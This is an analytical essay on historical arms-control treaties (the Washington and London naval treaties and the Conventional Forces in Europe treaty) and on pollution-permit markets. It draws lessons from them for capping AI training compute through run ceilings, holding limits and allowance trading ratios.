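Talks at Geneva in 1927 failed to settle the cruiser dispute. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on total tonnage, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan. The figures below come from the copy of the treaty, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, on the naval-history website NavWeaps.

| Class | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
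|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, at most 18 ships | 146,800 tons, at most 15 ships | 108,400 tons, at most 12 ships |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

If each navy used its full allotment of large-gun cruisers, the ships would average 10,000 tons for the United States, about 9,800 for Britain and 9,000 for Japan. The maximum number of ships works like a limit on the number of frontier-scale runs each developer can do.

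A looser version of this rule applied to destroyers. Ships above 1,500 tons could make up at most 16 percent of a navy's destroyer tonnage. A compute agreement could likewise let each holder use only a fixed share of its allowances for runs in the top size band, so negotiators would not have to choose a number of runs.

The treaty allowed some exchange between classes, but only within one navy. A state could move tonnage, ton for ton, between destroyers and cruisers with smaller guns, up to 10 percent of the receiving class's total. Britain, for example, could give up 19,220 tons of destroyers to raise its total for smaller-gun cruisers from 192,200 to 211,420 tons. No state could move tonnage into cruisers with 8-inch guns, the class that had caused the most trouble.

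The United States could also build 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns for each of its last three 8-inch cruisers that it chose not to build. That is about 1.5 tons for every ton it gave up, a bonus for moving away from the most powerful ships.

Negotiators apparently chose the odd figure to make the American and British cruiser fleets equal in tonnage, regardless of what an 8-inch cruiser was worth in battle. If the United States took the option three times, its cruisers would total 338,998 tons, two tons short of Britain's 339,000. Diplomats could easily set trading ratios for compute the same way, working backwards from the national shares they wanted.

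Even under a limit on total tonnage, navies preferred large ships. Britain had many trade routes to guard, and its 192,200 tons allowed either 19 cruisers of 10,000 tons or 38 of 5,000. It planned several small cruisers, hoping that others would follow. But the United States and Japan kept building large ones, so Britain switched to larger ships too, according to Time's *The Commons*.

France and Italy had no limits on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hansard's *Naval Armaments* from November 1931 lists 31 submarines under construction for France and 29 for Italy, compared with 15 for Britain, the United States and Japan combined. The lack of limits left France and Italy free to build against each other, but it does not explain all of the difference, because the two countries were already rivals and France had wanted a large submarine fleet since at least 1921.

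The other three included an escape clause because they worried about outsiders. If one of them felt threatened by construction in a country with no limit on its total tonnage, it could raise its own limit, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion. A compute cap with a similar clause would hold only while states outside it showed restraint.

### Totals end, size limits continue

Japan came to see the ratio between the fleets as a symbol of Western dominance, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. At the London conference of 1935–36, Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out when they refused. Its withdrawal ended limits on total tonnage among the major naval powers.

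Britain, France and the United States then signed a treaty in 1936 that limited only the size and guns of individual ships. Under the terms given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, battleships could still displace up to 35,000 tons. Before 1943, a country could not start a cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches, or a cruiser over 8,000 tons with smaller guns, unless another country's building threatened its security. The treaty also set rules on notice and kept the ban on transferring warships to foreign navies.

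A limit on ship size can last even when states dispute their relative rank, because it is the same for every state, whereas limits on total tonnage require states to specify who is entitled to more. The aggregate cap in a two-tier design would therefore probably be harder to maintain than the ceiling on single training runs, even if the cap did more to slow AI development. Trading might help a little, since a state with a small allocation could buy more allowances. But that state would still have to pay for what a rival had received free, so trading would do little to resolve the kind of complaint Japan made about its smaller tonnage.

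### Declared and real displacement

The treaties measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and supplies aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval-history blog, points out that no ship was ever in that condition. The definition was a compromise. The US Navy carried a lot of fuel because it needed to cross the Pacific, so a limit that counted fuel would have left its ships with less weight for guns and armour than Italian ships built for shorter voyages. Similarly, deciding which computation counts towards a training run would favour some developers over others.

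Several classes of ship exceeded their declared size or the treaty limit even under this definition:

| Ships | Declared size or treaty limit | Actual standard displacement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's *Mogami* cruisers | 8,500 tons declared | About 11,000 tons | 29% |
| Italy's *Zara* cruisers | 10,000-ton limit | 11,326 to 11,712 tons | 13% to 17% |
| Italy's *Littorio* battleships | 35,000-ton limit | About 40,100 tons for *Littorio* | 15% |

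Understating the tonnage of the *Mogami* cruisers helped Japan stay within its limit on total tonnage. A 10,000-ton cruiser would have been legal, but Japan had only 100,450 tons for all its cruisers with smaller guns. Declaring four ships at 8,500 tons each instead of 11,000 saved about 10,000 tons, a tenth of that total. The false figure also hid that each ship exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for a single cruiser.

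Japan gave the *Mogami* cruisers 6.1-inch guns, which put them in the lighter class, and began replacing them with 8-inch guns in 1939. This was legal because Japan's treaty obligations had ended by then, but it shows how quickly a state can upgrade a ship once an agreement ends. A developer could likewise upgrade a model that it had kept just below a run ceiling once the ceiling no longer applied.

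No inspectors checked compliance with the naval treaties, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found no sign that negotiators considered an inspection agency. Governments relied on each other's good faith and on naval attachés, officers posted to embassies who gathered information. Under the Washington treaty, governments had to send each other the dimensions and displacement of new capital ships and carriers. The 1930 treaty extended this requirement to most other warships, and the 1936 treaty required details at least four months before work began on the keel. A rival could estimate a ship's weight from its length, width and depth in the water, but only if the reported figures were true.

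The study concluded that states had largely honoured the naval treaties, which is hard to reconcile with the displacement figures. It also found fewer violations of the naval treaties than of the Treaty of Versailles, which had inspectors. It attributed this to the victors having imposed Versailles on Germany, whereas navies had negotiated their own limits. That may be part of the answer, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the short list of naval violations is weak evidence that good faith was enough to secure compliance.

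The lack of inspection also allowed false suspicions to grow. American officers believed that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands in breach of the Washington treaty, and no naval observers could visit to check. Japanese records later did not support the charge, but by then it had helped convince Americans that Japan would not keep its word. Some of these officers had scorned inspection at first but later wished for it.

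### How much the treaties changed the fleets

The strongest evidence that the limits mattered comes from capital ships. According to estimates in Hall's *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), Britain, the United States and Japan would have had 100 between them by 1923–24 if they had finished every one authorised by January 1919. The Washington treaty let them keep 50, and Britain was due to scrap four of these once it had built two replacements.

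But they might never have finished those 100 ships. The war had exhausted Britain. Japan's navy had already agreed to hold back its expansion for two years while a new government dealt with the aftermath of food riots. The navy's spending then rose steeply, from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921 by Fanning's figures. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, says Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold over the same years, and adds that an economic downturn threatened the building plans of all three countries. All three governments therefore had financial reasons to want a limit.

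Budgets and domestic politics often kept navies smaller than the treaties allowed. For years the United States did not build up to its limits because the public and Congress did not want to pay. Britain postponed two cruisers after the Geneva talks failed, according to Hansard for 16 November 1927, although no treaty limit on total tonnage required it to.

Governments could also present cuts they had already made as achievements of a treaty. In January 1930 Britain deleted an 8-inch cruiser from its 1929 programme (Hansard, 29 January 1930). Three months later the First Lord listed the same ship among the effects of the London treaty. The American reduction from 23 large cruisers to a maximum of 18 likewise consisted mostly of planned ships that had not been built.

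The limits probably mattered most for Japan, which was less reluctant to build than the United States. The 1968 study suggests that without the limits, the gap between the two fleets in the Pacific might have become much wider. Hall concludes that the system failed to halt naval rivalry. Naval Gazing (2019) argues that it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective, despite what it calls extensive cheating. Both judgements are plausible, because the treaties made the battleship race much smaller, but some of the rivalry moved to cruisers, and the agreement on totals collapsed once Japan valued expansion more than economy.

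AI developers have been expanding their compute rapidly, so the desire to save money is unlikely to help a compute agreement as much as it helped the naval treaties. The legal limits would have to do more to restrain developers, who would then have more reason to cheat.

### Lessons for run ceilings

Naval planners judged a cruiser by the ships it might have to fight, so the largest legal cruiser became the standard. Developers who compete for the same customers might likewise make the largest legal run their standard. The four-developer market did not include this effect. The value of a run there depended only on its own size, so Developer 4 chose a run of 3.6 units under a ceiling of 16.

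If a smaller model lost its customers to any rival trained at the ceiling, all four developers would want 16 units each. They would need 64 allowances when only 50 existed, so the ceiling might no longer make allowances cheap. A regulator should therefore assume that most serious developers will train right up to the ceiling, and set it low enough to allow for misreporting. If developers understated their runs as much as Japan understated the *Mogami* class, a ceiling of $10^{26}$ FLOP would let through runs of about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

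The Washington treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not total cruiser tonnage, so the number of cruisers at the limit could keep growing. Less than seven years after the treaty, Britain and the United States had 21 cruisers of 10,000 tons built or under construction. A ceiling on each training run without a cap on total compute would likewise let the number of runs at the limit keep growing, and chips are much quicker to redeploy than shipyards. If a cap left out some compute, such as inference or the chips of a state that had not joined, competition could move there, just as cruisers became more important partly because navies could not start new battleships.

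The naval treaties provide no evidence of how trade would affect such limits, because tonnage never moved between states and rich navies could not buy the allotments of poorer ones. The later treaty on conventional forces in Europe did allow transfers between states. Under the naval treaties, trade might have made matters worse. The United States left part of its tonnage unused for years, and Japan wanted a larger fleet. If sales had been allowed, Japan might have bought the unused American tonnage and built more ships. Such a sale could have benefited both countries financially while making the Pacific more dangerous.

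Limits on ships are also easier to verify than limits on training runs. A battleship takes years to build and is too big to hide, so rivals could at least count the hulls. A training run can finish in months inside a building that looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. Even with ships, naval attachés could miss thousands of tons in a single vessel, so a ceiling on training runs would need much better inspection than the naval treaties had.

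## The treaty on conventional forces in Europe: transferable shares under a limit on any one state

Under the naval treaties, no country could take over another's unused tonnage. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, came closer to tradable allowances. It set equal totals for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact for tanks and four other kinds of weapon between the Atlantic and the Urals. Countries on the same side could transfer shares of their total to one another, but none could exceed a fixed limit for any one country.

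The treaty limited how much any one state could hold, so it is mainly useful as evidence about limits on how much compute one holder can have. It is less useful as evidence about a per-run ceiling, which restricts an activity.

### Three layers of limits

Each group of states could have 20,000 tanks, and no single state could have more than 13,300, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993). Within those limits, the members of each group agreed on a maximum for each country and notified the other side. The Soviet Union and its five remaining allies settled their maxima in Budapest two weeks before the signing. The Soviet figures in this table come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on Maximum Levels for Holdings of Conventional Arms and Equipment* (1990), and the Russian figures date from after the Soviet Union broke up.

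| Weapons | Each group | Any one state | Soviet maximum, 1990 | Russian maximum, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 13,150 | 6,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 11,480 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 13,175 | 6,415 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 5,150 | 3,450 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 890 |

Negotiators wanted to keep any one country from owning more than about a third of these weapons in Europe. But the two groups had equal limits, so a third of the total was two thirds of one group's share, and the Soviet Union could still have far more tanks than its allies. Similarly, if a compute agreement divided its cap equally between two blocs that could not trade with each other, a developer limited to a third of the world total could use two thirds of its own bloc's allowances.

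The single-state limit applied to every country but mattered only to the Soviet Union. A White House fact sheet in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990) describes it as the provision that constrained Soviet forces most. The United States set its maximum at only 4,006 tanks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official US history, the Soviet Union had to get rid of 7,575 tanks to reach its maximum. It must therefore have had about 20,700 when it signed, more than the treaty allowed its whole group.

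### How a state could raise its maximum

Suppose Romania wanted to raise its maximum from 1,375 tanks to 1,575. Its group had already divided all 20,000 among its members, so one or more of the others would have to lower their maxima by a total of 200, either before Romania raised its own or at the same time. Romania would also have to notify every other party, including NATO's members, at least 90 days before the change took effect, and state its new maximum for each region.

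A state could raise its share only if others in its group lowered theirs by the same total, so Poland could not have taken over a share that Belgium, in the other group, did not want.

Under the Budapest agreement, a state in the Eastern group that wanted an increase also had to tell the other five, and those with an interest had 14 days to give their position. If they disagreed, the state had 21 days to call consultations, and it could go ahead only if every interested state consented. A country giving up nothing could therefore block a transfer between two others. In the four-developer market, this would let Developer 3 veto a sale from Developer 4 to Developer 1. Such a veto would protect bystanders, whose interests buyers and sellers have little reason to consider, but developers could also use it to hold back their competitors.

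States negotiated these reallocations rather than selling their shares. The rules set no price and created no market, so the treaty cannot be used to measure the gains from trade. A state also could not automatically use what another left unused. If Hungary kept 100 fewer tanks than its maximum, no other state could add 100 until Hungary formally lowered that maximum.

With $m_i$ for the maximum of state $i$, the tank limits within one group were

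$$\sum_i m_i \le 20{,}000 \quad \text{and} \quad m_i \le 13{,}300 \ \text{ for every state } i.$$

Suppose Poland had lowered its maximum from 1,730 tanks to 1,230 and offered the difference to the Soviet Union. The Soviet maximum would have risen from 13,150 to 13,650. The group's total would still have been 20,000, but the Soviet Union would have been 350 tanks over the single-state limit, so it could have accepted only 150 of the 500. Poland could have offered the other 350 to a smaller ally, but no cut by any ally could have raised the Soviet maximum any further.

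### Tanks moved within NATO

NATO used the flexibility to get rid of its oldest weapons. Under a programme nicknamed "cascading", members with newer equipment gave some of it to allies, who took on the matching duty to destroy weapons and could meet it by scrapping older ones. By the end of 1993, members had agreed to transfer 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armoured combat vehicles and 482 pieces of artillery, according to the official history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The United States supplied 1,994 of the tanks.

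NATO as a whole still had to destroy the same number of weapons, but both sides gained from the exchange. The donors avoided the cost of destroying good equipment, and the recipients modernised their armies. But the treaty counted tanks without regard to quality, so the alliance ended up with a stronger force than if each country had destroyed its own surplus. A limit in FLOP has the same weakness, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

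About three quarters of the tanks went to Greece and Turkey, which were rivals. In October 1993, in answer to a question in the House of Lords, a minister said the transfers had to fit within the treaty's limits on what each country could hold (Hansard (1993)). A limit on the group's total alone would not have restricted how many tanks Greece or Turkey each received.

Turkey could accept the tanks because its maximum was higher than its holdings, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels* explains. Its share of the NATO total did not have to change. This was like moving chips to a company that already had enough allowances to run them.

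By May 1996 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 58,000 weapons, according to the review conference's final document in the Federation of American Scientists' *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996). Some countries cut more than the treaty required because they were short of money, and the United States brought many of its forces home for its own reasons. By November 1995 NATO had 14,156 tanks, almost 6,000 below its limit.

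The treaty's boundary also gave the Soviet Union an easy way to avoid destroying weapons. Before signing, it moved more than 57,000 of them east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. It reassigned others to naval infantry, coastal defence and missile forces, which it claimed were exempt. After months of argument, it pledged in June 1991 to destroy at least 14,500 of the weapons it had moved and accepted limits on the naval and coastal forces' equipment. A compute agreement that counted chips only on the day of signing would give states the same reason to move them beforehand or relabel them as part of an exempt programme.

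### Dividing the Soviet share

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, before the treaty took effect. On 15 May 1992, eight of the new states met in Tashkent and divided its share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) gives these maxima for tanks:

| State | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 |
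| Belarus | 1,800 |
| Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia | 220 each |
| Moldova | 210 |
| Kazakhstan, within the treaty's area | 0 |

The eight also agreed that their maxima would never total more than the Soviet Union's 13,150. A compute regulator would need a similar rule for companies that split up. Without one, a developer at its holding limit could split into two firms, each with its own full limit.

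After the division, the single-state limit had almost no effect. Russia could have taken over the shares of all seven other states and still been 150 tanks below the limit of 13,300. Only those states' right to refuse prevented Russia from rebuilding the Soviet share.

Some of the new states exceeded their own limits. In November 1995 Belarus had 2,320 tanks, 520 too many, and Azerbaijan had 835 armoured combat vehicles against a limit of 220. In the Caucasus, fighting had destroyed some weapons, and nobody would take responsibility for others that the departing Russian army had left behind. The Eastern group still met its totals, partly because Russia had only 5,492 tanks, so an inspector who checked only those totals would have missed these problems.

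### Regional limits and Russia's flanks

The treaty also limited how many weapons each group could gather in one place. In the central zone, which included Germany and Poland, each group could have up to 7,500 tanks in active units. The limit was 10,300 for a larger zone that included the centre. A group could use any unused part of its central allotment elsewhere in the larger zone, but it could not move unused allotment inward, towards the old front line.

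The flank zone covered the northern and southern edges of Europe, from Norway and the Leningrad region to Turkey and the Caucasus. Each group could have up to 4,700 active tanks there. From early 1993 Russia argued that its part of the limit was too low for its security needs, especially in the North Caucasus, according to the US Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997). Under the Tashkent division Russia could keep 1,380 armoured combat vehicles in its part of the zone, including 800 in storage, but in January 1996 it had 4,397 there.

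The parties settled the dispute that May by removing several Russian regions and Ukraine's Odessa region from the flank zone while leaving the zone's limits unchanged. Russia had until 31 May 1999 to comply, and by then it could have up to 3,700 armoured combat vehicles in the original, larger zone. In return, it accepted separate limits in the removed regions and up to ten extra inspections a year.

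Russia could thus keep more than twice as many armoured combat vehicles in the original area, even though the official flank limit did not rise. Developers who failed to get a run ceiling raised might likewise lobby for a narrower definition of a run. Such a change would look technical and attract less attention than a higher ceiling.

The settlement also allowed Russia to seek larger shares of the Tashkent quotas through "free negotiations". Its neighbours doubted that they would be free. Georgia insisted that any reallocation respect its sovereignty, and the conference chairman said the clause would not apply to Azerbaijan, according to *Statements of the Chairman of the First Conference* (1997) on Overheid.nl. The US Senate then asked for assurances from all 16 NATO members, which jointly declared in May 1997 that the new document gave no country a right to demand another's quota, according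 to the Congressional Record on GovInfo.

Economists' usual assumption that a voluntary transfer leaves both sides better off is much less certain when the buyer has troops in or near the seller's country. In a compute market, a small developer might rent all its chips from a large company that also wanted to buy the developer's allowances. A regulator would have to prevent the company from making the sale a condition of renewing the lease.

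### When the groups no longer matched the alliances

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, but the treaty still divided Europe into the two groups of 1990. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, but their tanks still counted towards the same treaty total as Russia's. On the 1990 figures, NATO's members together were now entitled to 26,850 tanks, while Russia was entitled to 6,400.

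An adapted treaty, signed in Istanbul in November 1999, would have fixed this by deleting the definition of the two groups and setting limits for individual countries. But NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, which never happened, so the adapted treaty did not take effect.

Russia complained that NATO's enlargement let the alliance get around the group limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) calls a version of this argument false, because the limits applied to the treaty's Western group, which never included the new members. That reading of the text is correct, but the limits were supposed to balance two military alliances, and by then they plainly did not. Russia was partly responsible, since removing its troops would have cleared the way for the adapted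 treaty.

A holding limit on compute could become outdated in the same way if it applied to a fixed list of companies. If two developers merged, or one gained control of the other's decisions, a regulator would need to count their allowances together.

In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty from 12 December. The United States and several other states objected that the treaty had no provision for suspension. Russia answered that its right to withdraw must include the lesser right to suspend. Both arguments appear in the Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official Dutch record of the treaty.

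NATO's response was surprisingly mild. In November 2011 the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending Russia data and stopped accepting its inspections, but they continued to observe the limits on weapons. This was probably easy, because NATO had been far below its tank limit since at least 1995, and a country could comply without giving up any tanks it wanted. States that kept to a tight compute cap after a rival left would give up much more, and they would probably not wait years to respond.

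In June 2023, more than a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia gave notice that it would leave the treaty on 7 November. It cited NATO's enlargement and described Finland's accession as "the last straw". On the day Russia left, NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it. The United States, Britain and France did so from 7 December, and others followed over the next year. Several said they had suspended the treaty rather than withdrawn so that they could resume it if circumstances changed.

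The treaty required only 150 days' notice for withdrawal. An army cannot build many thousands of tanks in that time, but a developer could prepare an oversized training run during the notice period and start it the day after the period ended. A compute agreement would need either a longer notice period or some way to keep the necessary chips under joint control until the withdrawal took effect.

### What the single-state limit prevented

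The limit had its clearest effect in 1990. The Soviet Union claimed exactly the permitted maximum in three of the five categories, which suggests that it would have taken more if it could. Its five allies had divided only 6,850 tanks among themselves, and without the limit the Soviet Union might have pressed them for some. They might have refused anyway, because they were already moving out of Moscow's control.

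After 1991 the limit was too high to restrain anyone. It did not stop Russia from having over 50 percent more tanks than Ukraine under the Tashkent division. A country deciding whether it can defend itself cares more about the size of its neighbour's army than about its share of the continent's total. A limit on each developer's share of compute could similarly leave one developer far ahead of the others. If the limit were 20 percent and no rival had more than 5 percent, the leader could have four times as much compute as anyone else.

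The limit was also a fixed number, 13,300 tanks, so it became a larger share of the total as states reduced their forces. It was a third of the total that the treaty allowed, but 40 percent of the 33,217 tanks that the two groups had in November 1995. A fixed limit on compute holdings would instead tighten as the cap grew, as would a fixed run ceiling. A percentage limit would avoid both problems.

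Even a well-chosen holding limit would let a developer use all its allowances on a single training run. The treaty never limited how many of its tanks a state could use in a single attack, although the regional limits made it harder to gather them for one. With an aggregate cap of $10^{28}$ FLOP, a developer limited to a third of the allowances could train a model with $3.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 33 times the illustrative ceiling of $10^{26}$.

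## Pollution permits: local limits and trading ratios

American air-pollution law is closer to a run ceiling than the arms treaties are, because it limits how a plant may use allowances it has already bought. Since 1995 the Acid Rain Program has capped sulphur dioxide from power plants and let their owners trade allowances of one ton each. But under the Clean Air Act, which created the programme, holding allowances does not exempt a plant from the Act's other limits, including air-quality standards. If a plant's permit limits its emissions to protect a nearby town, the plant must obey that limit however many allowances it owns. It can sell the spare allowances or save them for a later year.

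Write $e_i$ for plant $i$'s emissions and $h_i$ for its allowances. Let $a_{ij}$ be the pollution that one of its tons adds at place $j$, $b_j$ the pollution already there from other sources, and $S_j$ the local standard. The two requirements are

$$e_i \le h_i \ \text{ for every plant } i \quad \text{and} \quad b_j + \sum_i a_{ij} e_i \le S_j \ \text{ for every place } j.$$

Trading can change the first limit for any plant but not the second. The second is more complicated than a run ceiling, which depends only on the run, because whether a town meets its standard depends on the wind and on every plant nearby.

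### What trading did to local pollution

Critics of pollution markets worried about "hot spots", places where local plants buy allowances instead of cleaning up. Deschenes and Weber (2025), in *Benefits, Costs, and Distributional Outcomes in an Environmental Market*, tested whether this happened with nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The NOx Budget Program capped summer emissions from 1,769 generating units in the eastern United States from 2003 to 2008. Deschenes and Weber used unregulated units, and the months when the cap did not apply, to predict what each regulated unit would have emitted without the market.

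The market cut monthly emissions by 28 percent, but unevenly. Coal units cut 112 tons a month on average, and individual changes ranged from a cut of 1,038 tons to an increase of 165. The cuts cost about $413 million in total. Requiring every coal unit to cut emissions by the same percentage would have cost about six times as much, roughly equal to an earlier study's estimate of the programme's benefits.

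The market and the uniform rule would nevertheless have improved air quality by similar amounts, both overall and for each demographic group. Plants that did the most damage were not systematically cheaper or more expensive to clean up, so trading had no general tendency to move pollution towards the worst places. (The comparison covers only fine particles, one of several ways in which nitrogen oxides do harm.)

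Evidence from other markets is mixed but mostly reassuring. Deschenes and Weber cite a study of twelve local offset markets that found no meaningful change in racial disparities. In southern California, one study found no conflict with equity goals, while another that modelled wind found larger improvements in richer areas. The evidence on sulphur trading seems less reassuring, as Henry, Muller and Mendelsohn measured increased damage from it in a 2011 paper, *The social cost of trading*.

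Compute lacks the feature that made nitrogen trading harmless. If danger rises with the size of a run, the developers who will pay most for allowances are often the ones whose extra units are most dangerous. In the four-developer market, trade moved 23.5 units to the developer with the largest run. A regulator could not count on trading being harmless by luck, as Deschenes and Weber found it was for nitrogen, and would need something like the Clean Air Act's second limit.

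### A one-way market in southern California

The trading rules of the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) took location into account. The program began in 1994 and covers nitrogen and sulphur oxides from factories and power plants around Los Angeles. According to *REgional CLean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM)*, a description by the regional air regulator, South Coast AQMD, the program replaced limits on individual pieces of equipment with one declining limit for each plant.

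The wind there usually blows inland, so coastal pollution also reaches inland towns. RECLAIM therefore divided the region into a coastal and an inland zone. New, relocated or expanding plants on the coast could buy credits only from other coastal plants, while those inland could buy from either zone. To make this enforceable, South Coast AQMD's *Rule 2007. Trading Requirements* (2007) requires each registered trade to identify the zone where the credits originated.

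The regulator's own audit, by Luong, Chau and colleagues (2005), found no distinct shift in where emissions occurred over the first ten years. The audit does not separate the effect of the zone rule from other influences, and in the tenth year plants also emitted about 20 percent less nitrogen oxide than their credits allowed. RECLAIM still required any new or modified equipment that raised emissions to use the best available control technology, however many credits a plant bought.

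A compute agreement could copy the one-way rule by letting large developers sell to small ones but not buy from them. In the four-developer market, Developer 1, otherwise the largest buyer, would then keep its grant of 12.5 units, and the other three would trade among themselves. Large runs would still be possible, because Developer 2 would expand to 24.1 units. Only 22 percent of the gains from trade would remain.

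### Permits defined by their effects

Montgomery's 1972 paper on permit markets also dealt with pollution that does different harm in different places. In his system, a permit is a right to add one unit of pollution at one particular place. A plant whose smoke reaches three towns needs permits for all three, in proportion to how much of each ton arrives there. If permits for place $j$ cost $p_j$, the plant cuts emissions until

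$$\text{cost of cutting one more ton} = \sum_j a_{ij} p_j.$$

Montgomery showed that with a separate permit market for each place, competitive trading meets the standard everywhere at the lowest total cost, however the permits are initially divided. The drawback is that a plant has to trade in the market for every place its pollution reaches.

A trading ratio simplifies this to one market. Suppose a ton from a coastal plant does three times as much harm as a ton from an inland one. The coastal plant then has to buy three inland allowances for each extra ton, and an inland plant that buys one coastal allowance may emit three tons. The harm stays the same in either direction even though the tonnage changes. In general, if $D_i$ is the harm from one more ton at plant $i$ and $r_i$ is the number of allowances it must surrender per ton, the damage-based ratio is

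$$\frac{r_i}{r_k} = \frac{D_i}{D_k}.$$

For compute, the trading ratio should depend on the size of the run, as it depends on location for pollution. If one more unit does three times as much expected harm in a run of 30 units as in a run of 10, it should need three times as many allowances. A ratio that applies to large allowance holders is a cruder substitute, because it also requires extra allowances from a large company for serving customers or running a hundred small experiments.

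An article from the Cato Institute describes trading ratios calculated between every pair of 10,000 American pollution sources, based on models of how emissions travel through the air to the people who breathe them. Nobody has comparable estimates of the harm from one more unit of compute in a large training run.

### When only the plants know their costs

Even a regulator that knew the damage exactly might do better with a different ratio. Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, consider regulators who must set the rules before they know how much cutting pollution will cost. The cap will be too tight if cuts turn out to be expensive and too loose if they turn out to be cheap. When plants have different ratios, trade changes total emissions, so a regulator can choose ratios that let emissions rise when cuts are expensive and fall when they are cheap.

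The example has two plants. A ton of emissions from Plant 1 does 10 units of damage, and a ton from Plant 2 does 12. Plant 1's costs are known, while Plant 2's are equally likely to be high or low. Ideally, Plant 2 would emit 13 tons if its costs are high and 3 if they are low.

| Trading rule | Allowances per ton, Plant 1 and Plant 2 | Plant 2's emissions, high and low cost | Expected loss compared with the ideal |
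|---|---|---|---|
| One for one | 1.00 and 1.00 | 11.5 and 6.5 | 7.25 |
| Damage-based | 0.92 and 1.10 | 10.05 and 5.95 | 7.38 |
| Best available ratio | 0.96 and 1.04 | 10.84 and 6.24 | 7.06 |

The damage-based ratio does worse than no ratio because it keeps total damage the same whether costs are high or low, even though more pollution would be worth allowing when cuts are expensive. The best ratio balances charging Plant 2 for its damage against letting it respond to its costs.

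The improvement in this example is small. Holland and Yates also study a hypothetical carbon market covering industry in China, Europe, the United States and South and South-East Asia. A ton of carbon does the same harm everywhere, so under the damage-based rule permits trade one for one. They find that the best ratios reduce the loss by between 0.13 and 21.7 percent, depending on the case. The largest reduction comes when only China's costs are uncertain, and the best ratios are then 0.80 for China and about 1.15 for the others.

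China gets the lenient ratio because its emissions are high when the carbon price is high. The same reasoning applied to compute would favour the largest developer. If Developer 1's value of compute doubled under free trade, the allowance price would rise from 0.50 to 0.89 and the developer's run would grow from 36 to 45.6 units. Because its compute use and the price rise together, this correction would lower its ratio if every unit of compute were equally harmful. A regulator who wants to raise that ratio has to believe that large runs or large holders are dangerous enough to outweigh the correction.

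Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, estimate that damage-based trading in a major American market for nitrogen oxide permits would have left society worse off than the one-for-one trading that the regulator actually used. They attribute this to emission cuts costing more than expected. With perfect information, damage-based trading is always an improvement, as they explain in the later version, Fowlie and Muller (2019), *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*. A price on emissions that varied with damage would have done better than the damage-based permit market.

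Individual ratios also encourage more lobbying than a single rate, because each company can argue that its own ratio should be lower. Holland and Yates think a regulator could manage about 50 separate ratios, which would cover every serious AI developer. But with so few companies, each would know exactly which decision to lobby against.

### A working transfer discount

The United States already cancels some allowances in every transfer on its market for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that are also powerful greenhouse gases. A company that sells 100 allowances has 105 deducted from its account. In the terms used for compute, that is a trading ratio of 1.05, or a transfer discount of just under 5 percent. The extra deduction is only 1 percent for allowances for a few protected uses, such as asthma inhalers.

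According to *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), the US Environmental Protection Agency's founding rule for the market, Congress required every transfer to reduce the total amount of HFCs that companies could make or import. This deduction is the same for large and small buyers and is unrelated to concentration.

Some commenters asked for a 10 percent deduction, to help the environment more. Others wanted 1 percent or even 0.1 percent, the rates EPA had used for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency answered that 10 percent might do less for the environment, because companies would trade less and so trigger fewer deductions. In an earlier market for similar chemicals, companies transferred between 5 and 30 percent of their allowances each year. At those rates, a 5 percent deduction would cancel between 0.25 and 1.5 percent of the main pool.

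A ratio that maximises cancellation therefore differs from one that minimises the largest purchase. *The environmentally optimal trading ratio* derives the first kind, assuming that the regulator values reductions below the cap. In the four-developer market, cancellation peaks at about 5.8 units with a ratio near 1.7. At higher ratios, Developer 1 buys so much less that cancellation falls, and at a ratio of about 2.8 it stops buying.

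### A higher ratio for the largest developer

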